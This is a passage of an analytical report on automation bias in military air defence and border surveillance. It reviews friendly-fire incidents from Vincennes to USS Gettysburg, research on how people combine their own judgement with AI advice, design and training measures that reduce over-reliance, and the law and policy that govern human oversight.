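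The false altitude also distorted the crew's memories. Several remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's report that day still gave 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His speed matches the ship's report, since 445 knots is 512 miles an hour.

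### The dispute over the track number

Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. Five minutes after the airliner took off, the old number belonged to a different aircraft about 200 km away. A crew member who then asked the computer for 4474 would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

Rogers later argued that this had happened. Dotterway (1992) supported him in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School that statistically compared the crew's recollections with the tapes. She concluded that the main failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart, and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. She had interviewed Rogers, who had an obvious interest in this explanation, but she also used the investigators' data.

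Fogarty had ruled out a track-number problem because he found that the data link had never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once. But someone could still have looked up the old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. According to the investigation's timeline, one console operator selected 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missile launch.

The data for that aircraft only partly match the crew's account. Its speed was 448 knots, very close to the 445 and 450 that crew members reported for the airliner, but its altitude at the time was 11,900 feet, well above 7,800 feet. A mix-up could therefore explain the wrong speed better than the wrong altitude, unless the aircraft descended quickly afterwards. The published evidence makes a mix-up plausible but does not prove it.

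### The same aircraft seen from another ship

The frigate USS Sides was about 33 km from Vincennes and also tracked the airliner. Its crew read a civil-style Mode III code and a rising altitude, and two of them judged that the aircraft was an airliner carrying pilgrims. The captain considered it no threat to his ship because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, earlier flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he recalls that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

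The comparison with Sides suggests that the sensor data were good enough for a correct judgement, but it is not a fair test of the two crews because the airliner was flying towards Vincennes and would pass Sides at a distance, and Sides was not in a gunfight. Two of Sides's crew also remembered the pilgrim flight, but the officer they should have told did not remember hearing about it.

Vincennes sent nine radio warnings during the approach, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The airliner's pilots did not answer, and the ship's crew treated their silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with their climb to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Fogarty recommended that ships read out the aircraft's IFF code, which its pilots would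 recognise.

Aegis gave the crew no advice to reject, so CSET's description of the case as a bias against the machine is not quite right. The crew trusted a reading from one piece of equipment, did not check the figures from another, and relied on each other for the rest. They made the first error at identification, when they matched an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft. That error became more dangerous at threat evaluation, when the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending made the supposed fighter seem to be attacking.

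### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system classified aircraft, and its crews believed the classifications. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people in all. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes both cases from the Army's side in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

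In the first case, the radar detected the Tornado, but the software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, so the crew's response was permitted if the label was right. This is the clearest commission error among these cases because the crew acted on the wrong label.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check a target again before launch. A battery shot down the F-18 while this order was in force. Electromagnetic interference had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, in which a ready launcher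 fires at once.

The interceptor flew towards the false ballistic missile track and switched on its own seeker, which found the F-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The F-18 case began with a false detection, two stages earlier than the Tornado case. The tactical director believed the false track enough to prepare for it, but he did not decide to fire. He misunderstood what his order would do in the mode the batteries were using. The standby rule was meant to add a human decision, but under it his order to get ready caused the batteries to fire. Calling the case automation bias would obscure his misunderstanding, which was the most important step.

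An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board knew which tracks were false when it assessed the evidence, and the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to CSET's summary, the panel blamed a chain of human and mechanical failures in which each step failed to catch the previous error. It criticised the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. That mission was to protect troops from a small number of missiles while many friendly aircraft flew overhead, so an error that would be rare for any one aircraft had many chances to occur.

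Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer told him that the manufacturer had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead. Patriot operates in lower airspace, where aircraft, missiles and clutter mix, and Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous objects reliably. A rule-based system that meets a different mix of objects from the one it was designed for has much the same trouble as a neural network under distribution shift.

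Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Patriot's reputation was then high after the 1991 Gulf War, in which there had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

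### How the Army and Navy used similar automation

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. In both, a person can identify every track by hand or let the software do it. The software can also pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. CSET compares the two because the Army and Navy chose to use these settings differently.

The Army's official 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics cited by CSET say that training consisted of rote drills and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy divided the identification of a track among several qualified sailors, who could do it manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

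CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement. This probably refers to the Tornado shootdown, since Hawley describes the batteries in the F-18 case as automatic. If so, one of the two shootdowns had a human fully in the loop, but the approval added no protection because the person had no independent reason to refuse.

The Navy's distrust of its equipment did not always lead to caution. The same 1991 manual includes the instruction that, if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who distrusted the equipment and followed this instruction could still shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

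The comparison is at best suggestive evidence about policy, because it covers only three shootdowns in two wars 15 years apart and the two services faced different threats. Part of the Navy's documented approach also dates from after the Vincennes case and may be a response to it. CSET concludes that neither approach is safe from disaster. The comparison does show that operators can develop different working habits on systems with nearly identical functions, so a buyer cannot tell from the software's capabilities alone how operators will use it.

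### USS Gettysburg and a fault that the new watch did not know about

The Navy prefers human judgement, which failed again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser had reached the Red Sea four days earlier. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile deactivated before impact.

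The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet after misidentifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones and cruise missiles at US ships that day. The jet's crew at first thought the cruiser had fired at a Houthi weapon, but then saw its missile turn towards them.

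Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that investigators found regular outages in Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share tracks. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch on Gettysburg changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

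Suppose 20 objects approach a ship, 19 of them friendly jets and one a missile, and a working identification friend or foe (IFF) system gets a reply from 95% of friendly jets. On average, about one jet and the missile do not reply, so an object that does not reply has about a 51% chance of being the missile. If the ship's own IFF equipment has failed, it gets no reply from any of the 20, and the chance is 5%. An operator who does not know about the failure sees the same blank field as when the system works, and so overestimates the chance of a missile about tenfold.

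The screens were accurate in the sense that the system had not identified the jets. The error arose at identification, where a missing reply caused by the ship's faulty IFF looked like evidence about the aircraft. Marking the IFF field "not working" instead of leaving the contact "unknown" would have helped.

Investigators did not accept the equipment faults as an excuse. They found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognized the aircraft as friendly and, according to Task & Purpose, called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". In a statement reported by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the ship, meaning subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough.

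That judgement is much harsher than the one on Vincennes, where Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Yet both captains received a wrong identification from their own crew during an attack. The verdicts may differ because stronger evidence was available on Gettysburg, where the jets belonged to the ship's own strike group and were returning to their carrier. The difference also shows that an official finding of fault depends on what investigators think a captain should have checked, as well as on what went wrong.

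### The two laser shots in Texas

In February 2026 the US military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency near Fort Hancock, Texas. As in the Gettysburg case, the people firing did not have the information that would have identified the aircraft as friendly. The agency had never sent it, whereas on Gettysburg the equipment had failed to pass it on.

Earlier that month, a laser crew near Fort Bliss, beside El Paso, had fired at an object that press reports described as a party balloon. Reports conflict on the date and on whether the shot hit anything. If the object was a balloon, the error occurred during classification, one stage earlier than the error involving the drone.

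Neither shot is known to have followed an automated classification. Until the government releases the sensor data and the labels on the operators' screens, the shots can be cited as evidence of poor coordination and a low standard of proof for firing, but not as evidence that software misled anyone.

### Alarms not acted on in South Korea and Israel

In February 2021, a North Korean man in a diving suit swam ashore in the sector of South Korea's 22nd Infantry Division and crawled through a drainage pipe under the coastal fence. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff found that he had appeared on surveillance cameras ten times and that soldiers had missed him eight times. The system raised two alarms, but the soldiers on watch did not act on either.

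Detection and display both worked for those two alarms, but the operators disregarded correct alarms, the opposite of the error in the Tornado case. They may have had good reason to expect false alarms if the coastal equipment performed like the front-line sensors that had averaged 320 false alarms a day at one outpost the year before.

On 1 January 2022, a man climbed the fence in the same division's sector and crossed into North Korea. This time soldiers responded to the alarm, but the team sent to the fence found no damage and reported nothing unusual. Cameras had filmed the man five times, but the operators did not notice him live. When they replayed the video, they looked at the wrong minutes because the recorder's clock was inaccurate. The failure was in how the soldiers checked the alarm, so teaching them to take alarms more seriously would not have helped.

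Israel's failure on 7 October 2023 was mainly one of planning. The barrier around Gaza had cameras, radars and remotely operated guns. Hamas attacked these with drones and gunfire at the start of its assault, then broke through the barrier in many places. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in 2025, found that commanders had relied too heavily on the barrier and on advance warning from intelligence, and had kept too few troops nearby to stop a mass attack. Officers had also noticed unusual signs during the night but judged that they did not point to an imminent attack.

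This resembles an omission error across a whole border, because commanders treated the absence of a clear warning as evidence of safety and positioned their troops accordingly. The mistake takes longer to correct than that of an operator who can look at another screen, since troops sent elsewhere need hours to return. The sensors were also among the first targets, so commanders lost them when they needed them most.

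### What inquiries can establish

An inquiry can reconstruct how one failure led to another, which is difficult to do in an experiment. No experimenter would have thought to combine a range setting left near an airport, unusual weather, a late flight and a display without altitude. Removing any one of these might have saved Flight 655. Only an inquiry is likely to uncover some failures of precautions, such as the standby order that triggered the missile launch against the F-18.

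Individual cases cannot provide error rates. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18%. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The count also leaves out every friendly aircraft that flew past a battery unharmed, so it does not measure the risk to a pilot on a given flight. The Vincennes case cannot provide an error rate either. US ships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shootdown, but the investigators did not check how often a crew had nearly made the same mistake in those encounters.

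Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out cases that ended well. If an operator notices that a label is wrong and holds fire, there is usually no public report. If an operator follows a correct label and stops a real attack, the case is recorded as a success for the system, and nobody asks whether the operator checked the label. A list of shootdowns therefore makes human judgement look worse than it is, and it cannot show whether people correct more errors than they introduce.

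Investigators' sources can also be wrong or incomplete. Witnesses on Vincennes sincerely remembered an altitude that the aircraft reached only after the missile hit it. Without the tapes, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. But the tapes did not cover the large displays, so even in this case nobody can say exactly what those displays showed when the captain turned the firing key.

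Most of these cases involved older automation. Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, and investigators could compare a track with the rule that had classified it. Some of the faults would be just as dangerous with a modern classifier, because a neural network cannot correct an IFF reply attached to the wrong aircraft or a broken link that nobody has reported. The cases provide much less evidence about overconfident scores or failures on unfamiliar objects. An inquiry into a wrong label from a neural network would need the original image, the scores for every class, the exact version of the network and a recording of the operator's screen.

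## Design, training and staffing that reduce over-reliance

Human approval prevents a mistake only if the operator has some reason to refuse. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that their system had labelled a missile, and they had no independent reason to doubt the label. Better displays, training and staffing can give operators such reasons, but measures that help them reject more wrong labels can also make them reject more correct ones.

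*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, as in a watch room.

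Where policy requires a human decision, the comparison with people alone matters more, and it favours using the software. The other comparison shows that people and software together are often less accurate than the better of the two alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages cannot predict how a particular system will perform.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

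In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and fell when it gave a middling one. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

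Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are p/(1 − p), and "AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply them. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so they gave the AI too little weight. Underweighting it would, by itself, reduce how much they gained from good advice, but would not make them worse than they were without it.

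The harm came instead from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 5% of the objects in a border sector are drones, and from the same thermal image an operator thinks one object is 60% likely to be a drone while the classifier gives 30%. Because 30% is far above 5%, an operator who treats the two estimates as independent raises the estimate to 92%, or to 71% with the radiologists' weights. But if objects that look 60% likely to the operator usually score 80% on the classifier, a score of 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

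In about a quarter of the radiologists' assessments, the AI's evidence, taken at face value, pointed toward the correct answer and was not overstated. In those cases, the average gap between the radiologists' stated probability and the correct answer fell by 11 percentage points. In the other cases, it rose by 3 to 4 points, which almost exactly cancelled the improvement.

This mistake probably occurs in watch rooms too, because an operator and a classifier often read the same picture. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. The radiologists had no time limit and spent almost three minutes on each patient, and patients do not disguise their illnesses. The radiologists also examined every X-ray, whereas a border operator may never look at an object that raised no alert, so the experiment provides little evidence about omission errors. Border operators, who usually have less training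 in reading images, might give the machine too much weight, whereas the radiologists gave it too little.

### What the screen shows, and when

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the teams' performance, although a confidence score should draw the operator's attention to doubtful labels. The radiologists did worse when they saw mid-range probabilities.

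A display could also show how the score has changed over time. A label of "drone, 70%" might follow scores of 40% and 55%, or scores of 95% and 85%. If the score falls as the object approaches and the image gets sharper, the operator has a reason to look again. A score that stays at 70% for a minute is little stronger evidence than a single reading, because successive images are nearly the same. The radiologists saw one fixed number for each condition, so their results do not show whether a trend would help.

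Showing the thermal image beside the label makes checking faster. This should reduce what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, but it does less for an operator who sees the wings in the image and still follows the label. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes a hiring experiment with 93 participants. Participants who saw a single score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

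The radiologists could see the X-ray throughout, and on average they gained nothing from the AI but did gain from the clinical history. For a border operator, the equivalent is information the classifier lacks, such as patrol positions, registered flights and whether the IFF equipment is working. The border agency's flight plan would have given the laser crew near Fort Hancock a reason not to fire, however clear the sensor picture was.

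Operators can also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues that Romeo and Conti summarise, 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who were given it with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and did about as well when the advice was right. They liked these arrangements less because of the extra mental effort.

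Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, and found that judging before seeing the AI's answer made them less accurate overall but harder to mislead when the AI was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to a wrong answer, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after its answer matched theirs. People who judge first may also still defer to the AI, as Holbrook's participants did in the simulated drone strikes when they reversed more than half of their answers after the robot gave a different one.

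Recording a first judgement for each of the example sector's 205 daily alerts would take 68 minutes a day, at 20 seconds per alert. The operator by the river had three minutes, which is enough. But even if the screen hides the label, the operator knows from the alert that the software flagged the track. For a more independent judgement, the system would have to mix in some tracks that raised no alert. This would also give operators practice at finding what the software misses. In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, described in the same review, people found this harder than spotting false alarms.

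### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let operators judge whether the machine's reasoning is sound. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and some experiments found that they did harm. In one of these, described by Romeo and Conti, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. The maps improved accuracy when the software was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

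People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. Long explanations can make this worse by adding to the workload, and very short ones leave out what a person would need to find a mistake.

In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions. They argue that people use an explanation when it saves them effort on a hard task. An operator trained to read radar spectrograms can quickly check "rotor turning 80 times a second" against one that shows the rotor's lines, whereas "high similarity to known drones" gives the operator nothing to check.

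### Letting the software abstain

A classifier can withhold its label when its confidence is low and pass the object to a person. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 objects, 8 of them among the 800 it classifies with high confidence and 42 among the other 200. If an operator working without the label gets 10% of those 200 wrong, the operator makes 20 mistakes instead of the classifier's 42, and the total falls to 28. This is about the same as the 29 mistakes left by the careful operator in the earlier example, who checked all 1,000 objects. At a minute per check, checking 200 objects takes 3 hours 20 minutes instead of almost 17 hours for all 1,000.

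Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. The best division rarely used a radiologist with AI. When missing a disease was serious enough, radiologists took about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. For one common finding, this division would have reduced errors and saved half the cost of the radiologists' time.

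These figures come from a calculation, not a trial, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew that only difficult cases reached them. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

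Border surveillance software could dismiss obvious birds automatically and send doubtful objects to the operator without a label. It should not decide alone that something is a target just because its score is high. Withholding doubtful labels does not prevent wrong labels that the classifier gives with high confidence, as it can with a new model of drone or in unfamiliar weather, so a unit still has to check a random sample of high-confidence labels.

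### Training

Warning people about the machine's mistakes can make them check more, as it did in the hiring experiment. In the mammogram experiment, however, positive or negative information about the AI made no significant difference to the radiologists. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how they use it. In a study of 116 people by Nourani and colleagues, those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

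A course for border operators should include failures from the first day, mixed with correct labels so that trainees do not learn to distrust everything. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists performance figures and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, but this was not enough to make the predictions useful. Failures from the unit's own sector would probably teach more, such as a gliding goose that the classifier gave a 70% score for "drone". Subject knowledge also helps. In a small experiment with 40 students assessing loans, those given information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions.

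Operators who practise without the AI keep up the skill they need to overrule it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments they describe used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for two tasks. At recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

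Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. This fits the West Point experiment, in which the cadets were better than the civilians at identifying aircraft and followed wrong advice less often, but neither result proves that practice would have the same effect. Operators can practise on recorded footage without turning off the software on a live border. This takes up the operator's time, and someone else has to watch the screen.

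Giving people feedback on their own reliance may not help them correct it. Romeo and Conti report that feedback designed to adjust trust did not help 160 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. A monthly review of an operator's real mistakes might work better than feedback in a short experiment, but a force would have to test that. Feedback after every image could backfire, since it was associated with greater reluctance to report rare targets in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

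Operators also need new training when the software changes, as Tesla's driver assistance shows. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars through a software update that made warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent. CSET notes that the update came with a written summary but no training or certification. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later. CSET recommends standards that users must meet to show they understand a system. A border force could require operators to requalify after every major update, because habits that suited the old version can cause errors with the new one.

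### Second reviewers

Two people's checks are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Checks by two people who see the same machine label are not independent, because a wrong label pushes both towards the same mistake. Suppose the software gives 100 wrong labels and each reviewer catches 30. If their mistakes were independent, the second reviewer would catch 21 of the 70 that the first missed, leaving 49 undetected.

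But suppose 60 of the wrong labels come with a picture that seems to confirm them, and neither reviewer catches any of those. Each reviewer catches three-quarters of the other 40, which is still 30. Together they miss about 62 wrong labels, so the second reviewer catches about 8 that the first missed, instead of 21. Choosing a senior reviewer does not solve this. In a study of 27 radiologists that Romeo and Conti summarise, the accuracy of the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46% when the software was wrong.

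A second reviewer should see neither the system's label nor the first reviewer's answer, and should use a different sensor if possible. Even without a label, two people looking at the same warm pixel can both mistake a goose for a drone. Similarly, several officers on USS Vincennes repeated an F-14 report that came from one misread IFF reply.

A second review of every alert would raise the example sector's workload from 17 to 34 hours a day, so a unit would probably reserve it for decisions to jam or shoot. Letting either reviewer stop the action also blocks more correct decisions. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 2% of correct labels would together reject about 4% of them.

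### Workload, time and authority

Operators who cannot check everything will accept some labels unchecked. In a simulation with 30 people controlling drones, Alami and colleagues interpreted over-reliance partly as a way to reduce mental workload. A commander can limit alert checking to, for example, half of each operator's time. The sector's 17 hours of checks a day would then need an average of 1.4 operators on duty around the clock. If the unit has only one, the commander can raise the alert threshold and accept more misses. Otherwise, operators will skip checks on their own, and nobody will know which ones they skipped.

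Time matters for single decisions too. In Cao and colleagues' experiment with 40 people, participants followed the AI's suggestion more when they had less time to decide after seeing it, while a longer first look led them to trust their own judgement. A unit can gain time by placing sensors farther forward. Against a drone flying at 20 metres a second, each extra minute of checking requires detection 1.2 km farther out. The unit also needs a rule for when time runs out, such as tracking the object or sending a patrol instead of firing.

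Telling operators that they are responsible is cheaper, but it had no significant effect on checking in the hiring experiment. Bonuses for accuracy did not significantly change the radiologists' results either. Neither experiment reproduced the fear of punishment. A force can reduce that fear by judging each decision on what the operator could have known, and by reviewing cases where operators followed a wrong label as strictly as cases where they rejected a correct one.

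Operators who can override the system's labels reject correct ones as well as wrong ones. The force has to measure both kinds of override to know whether operators remove more errors than they add.

### Measuring reliance in service

The overall override rate cannot show whether operators rely on the software too much. The table compares two invented shifts that each handled 1,000 labels, 50 of them wrong.

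| | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in total | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong labels overridden | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct labels overridden | 10 of 950 (1%) | 45 of 950 (5%) |
| Mistakes left by software and operator together | 20 | 90 |

Suppose two shifts override the software's threat labels equally often, but shift B leaves more mistakes than the software would make alone. To detect this difference, the force has to know which labels were right, so it needs to check random samples of both overridden and accepted labels.

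The force can seed the operator's display with test tracks for which the force already knows the right answer, much as airport X-ray machines insert test images. Some tracks should have a correct label, some a wrong one, and some should show an intruder without an alert. The last group measures omission errors, which override rates don't capture. The software must block any order to send a patrol to a test track or fire at it before the order leaves the room, and then tell the operator that the track was a test.

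Estimating how often operators correct wrong labels takes many tests. Even if they correct 120 of 200 wrong test labels, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 67%. Five tests a shift, at five minutes each, would take 25 minutes of an operator's time. Operators may also become more alert than usual if they learn to expect tests.

The system can also log whether the operator opened the camera image and how long they looked at it. If the camera needs eight seconds to turn and focus, an operator who decides in three seconds cannot have used the image. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that the operator checked the image well. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists spent 4% longer on a case when they had the AI's prediction, without becoming more accurate. Operators who know that the force is timing them could also leave the image open without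 studying it, so the force should consider viewing times together with results on test tracks.

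## What law and military policy require of the human operator

Most rules on human oversight require a person to make or supervise the decision, but none of the main ones specifies what share of the machine's mistakes that person must catch. How much checking the rules require depends first on whether the operator is fighting a war or policing a border.

### War and border policing

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but not on civilians, a principle called distinction. It also requires attackers to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify their targets. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The fullest statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States never ratified, although it accepts many of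 the rules as customary law. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so an operator with three minutes and a thermal camera must do more checking than an operator with ten seconds and no image.

Human rights law governs border control in peacetime and limits force much more tightly than the law of armed conflict does. Under United Nations principles from 1990, officers may use firearms against people only in the face of a grave threat to life or of serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when they have no other way to protect life. Even if a system correctly labels someone a smuggler, that label alone does not justify shooting, because the test is what the person is about to do. Shooting down an uncrewed drone raises a right-to-life issue only if it endangers people below.

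Soldiers who support border police in peacetime are subject to policing rules. The UN's 1979 code of conduct for law enforcement officials covers military personnel who exercise police powers. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the Army from enforcing civilian law, so soldiers on the southern border mostly detect people and report them to Border Patrol agents. The agent who acts on the software's label is therefore often not the person who read it, and may know only what they heard over the radio. Since 2025, soldiers may also briefly detain trespassers in strips of border land that the government has turned into military zones.

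NATO's planned sensor strip on its eastern flank would work under peacetime rules until a conflict began. After that, a label that justified sending a patrol the day before could justify a missile strike, with no change in the software.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only advises

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not quantify "appropriate". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by the human's role in targeting, not by what the weapon is made of. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

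The directive covers some decision-support software but not all of it. Its semi-autonomous category includes weapons whose software finds, tracks and prioritises possible targets for an operator. The directive therefore applies to the threat-ranking software in an air-defence system such as Patriot, and it requires that the weapon be tested and that operators have a clear display of the system's status. The display requirement addresses the kind of fault that misled the crew of USS Gettysburg, whose screens did not show that the IFF equipment had failed.

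Stand-alone software that merges sensor reports and sends a ranked list to whichever unit is free is not a weapon, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. They are right about stand-alone software, including most border surveillance software, but less so about software built into a weapon. If both kinds of software used the same classifier, it could give two units the same wrong label, but only the copy built into the weapon would have gone through the directive's tests.

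On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

Policy appears to be heading toward letting AI initiate actions that humans now initiate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical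 operational decisions. This does not contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice, but it gives no assurance that the practice will continue.

A memo on counter-drone equipment that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 affects border units more directly. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. A thermal camera with a classifier could therefore avoid close legal scrutiny even if a laser crew fires solely because of the label it assigns.

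The memo also requires approvers to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. This saves months of duplicated work, but error rates can differ even when the threat is the same. For example, Lenhard and colleagues' thermal detector missed far more drones in urban areas than over water. The memo does not change the rules on when units may use the equipment. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

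### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Under one clause, these states should train the personnel who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and a state can meet the clause by running a course without checking whether operators then catch more errors. Experiments on training have produced mixed results.

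A UN group of government experts has negotiated for years over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, directed states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command.

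By August 2026 the draft was more specific. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed a ban on using such weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects, and a paragraph listing practical measures for human judgement and control. The experts then adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

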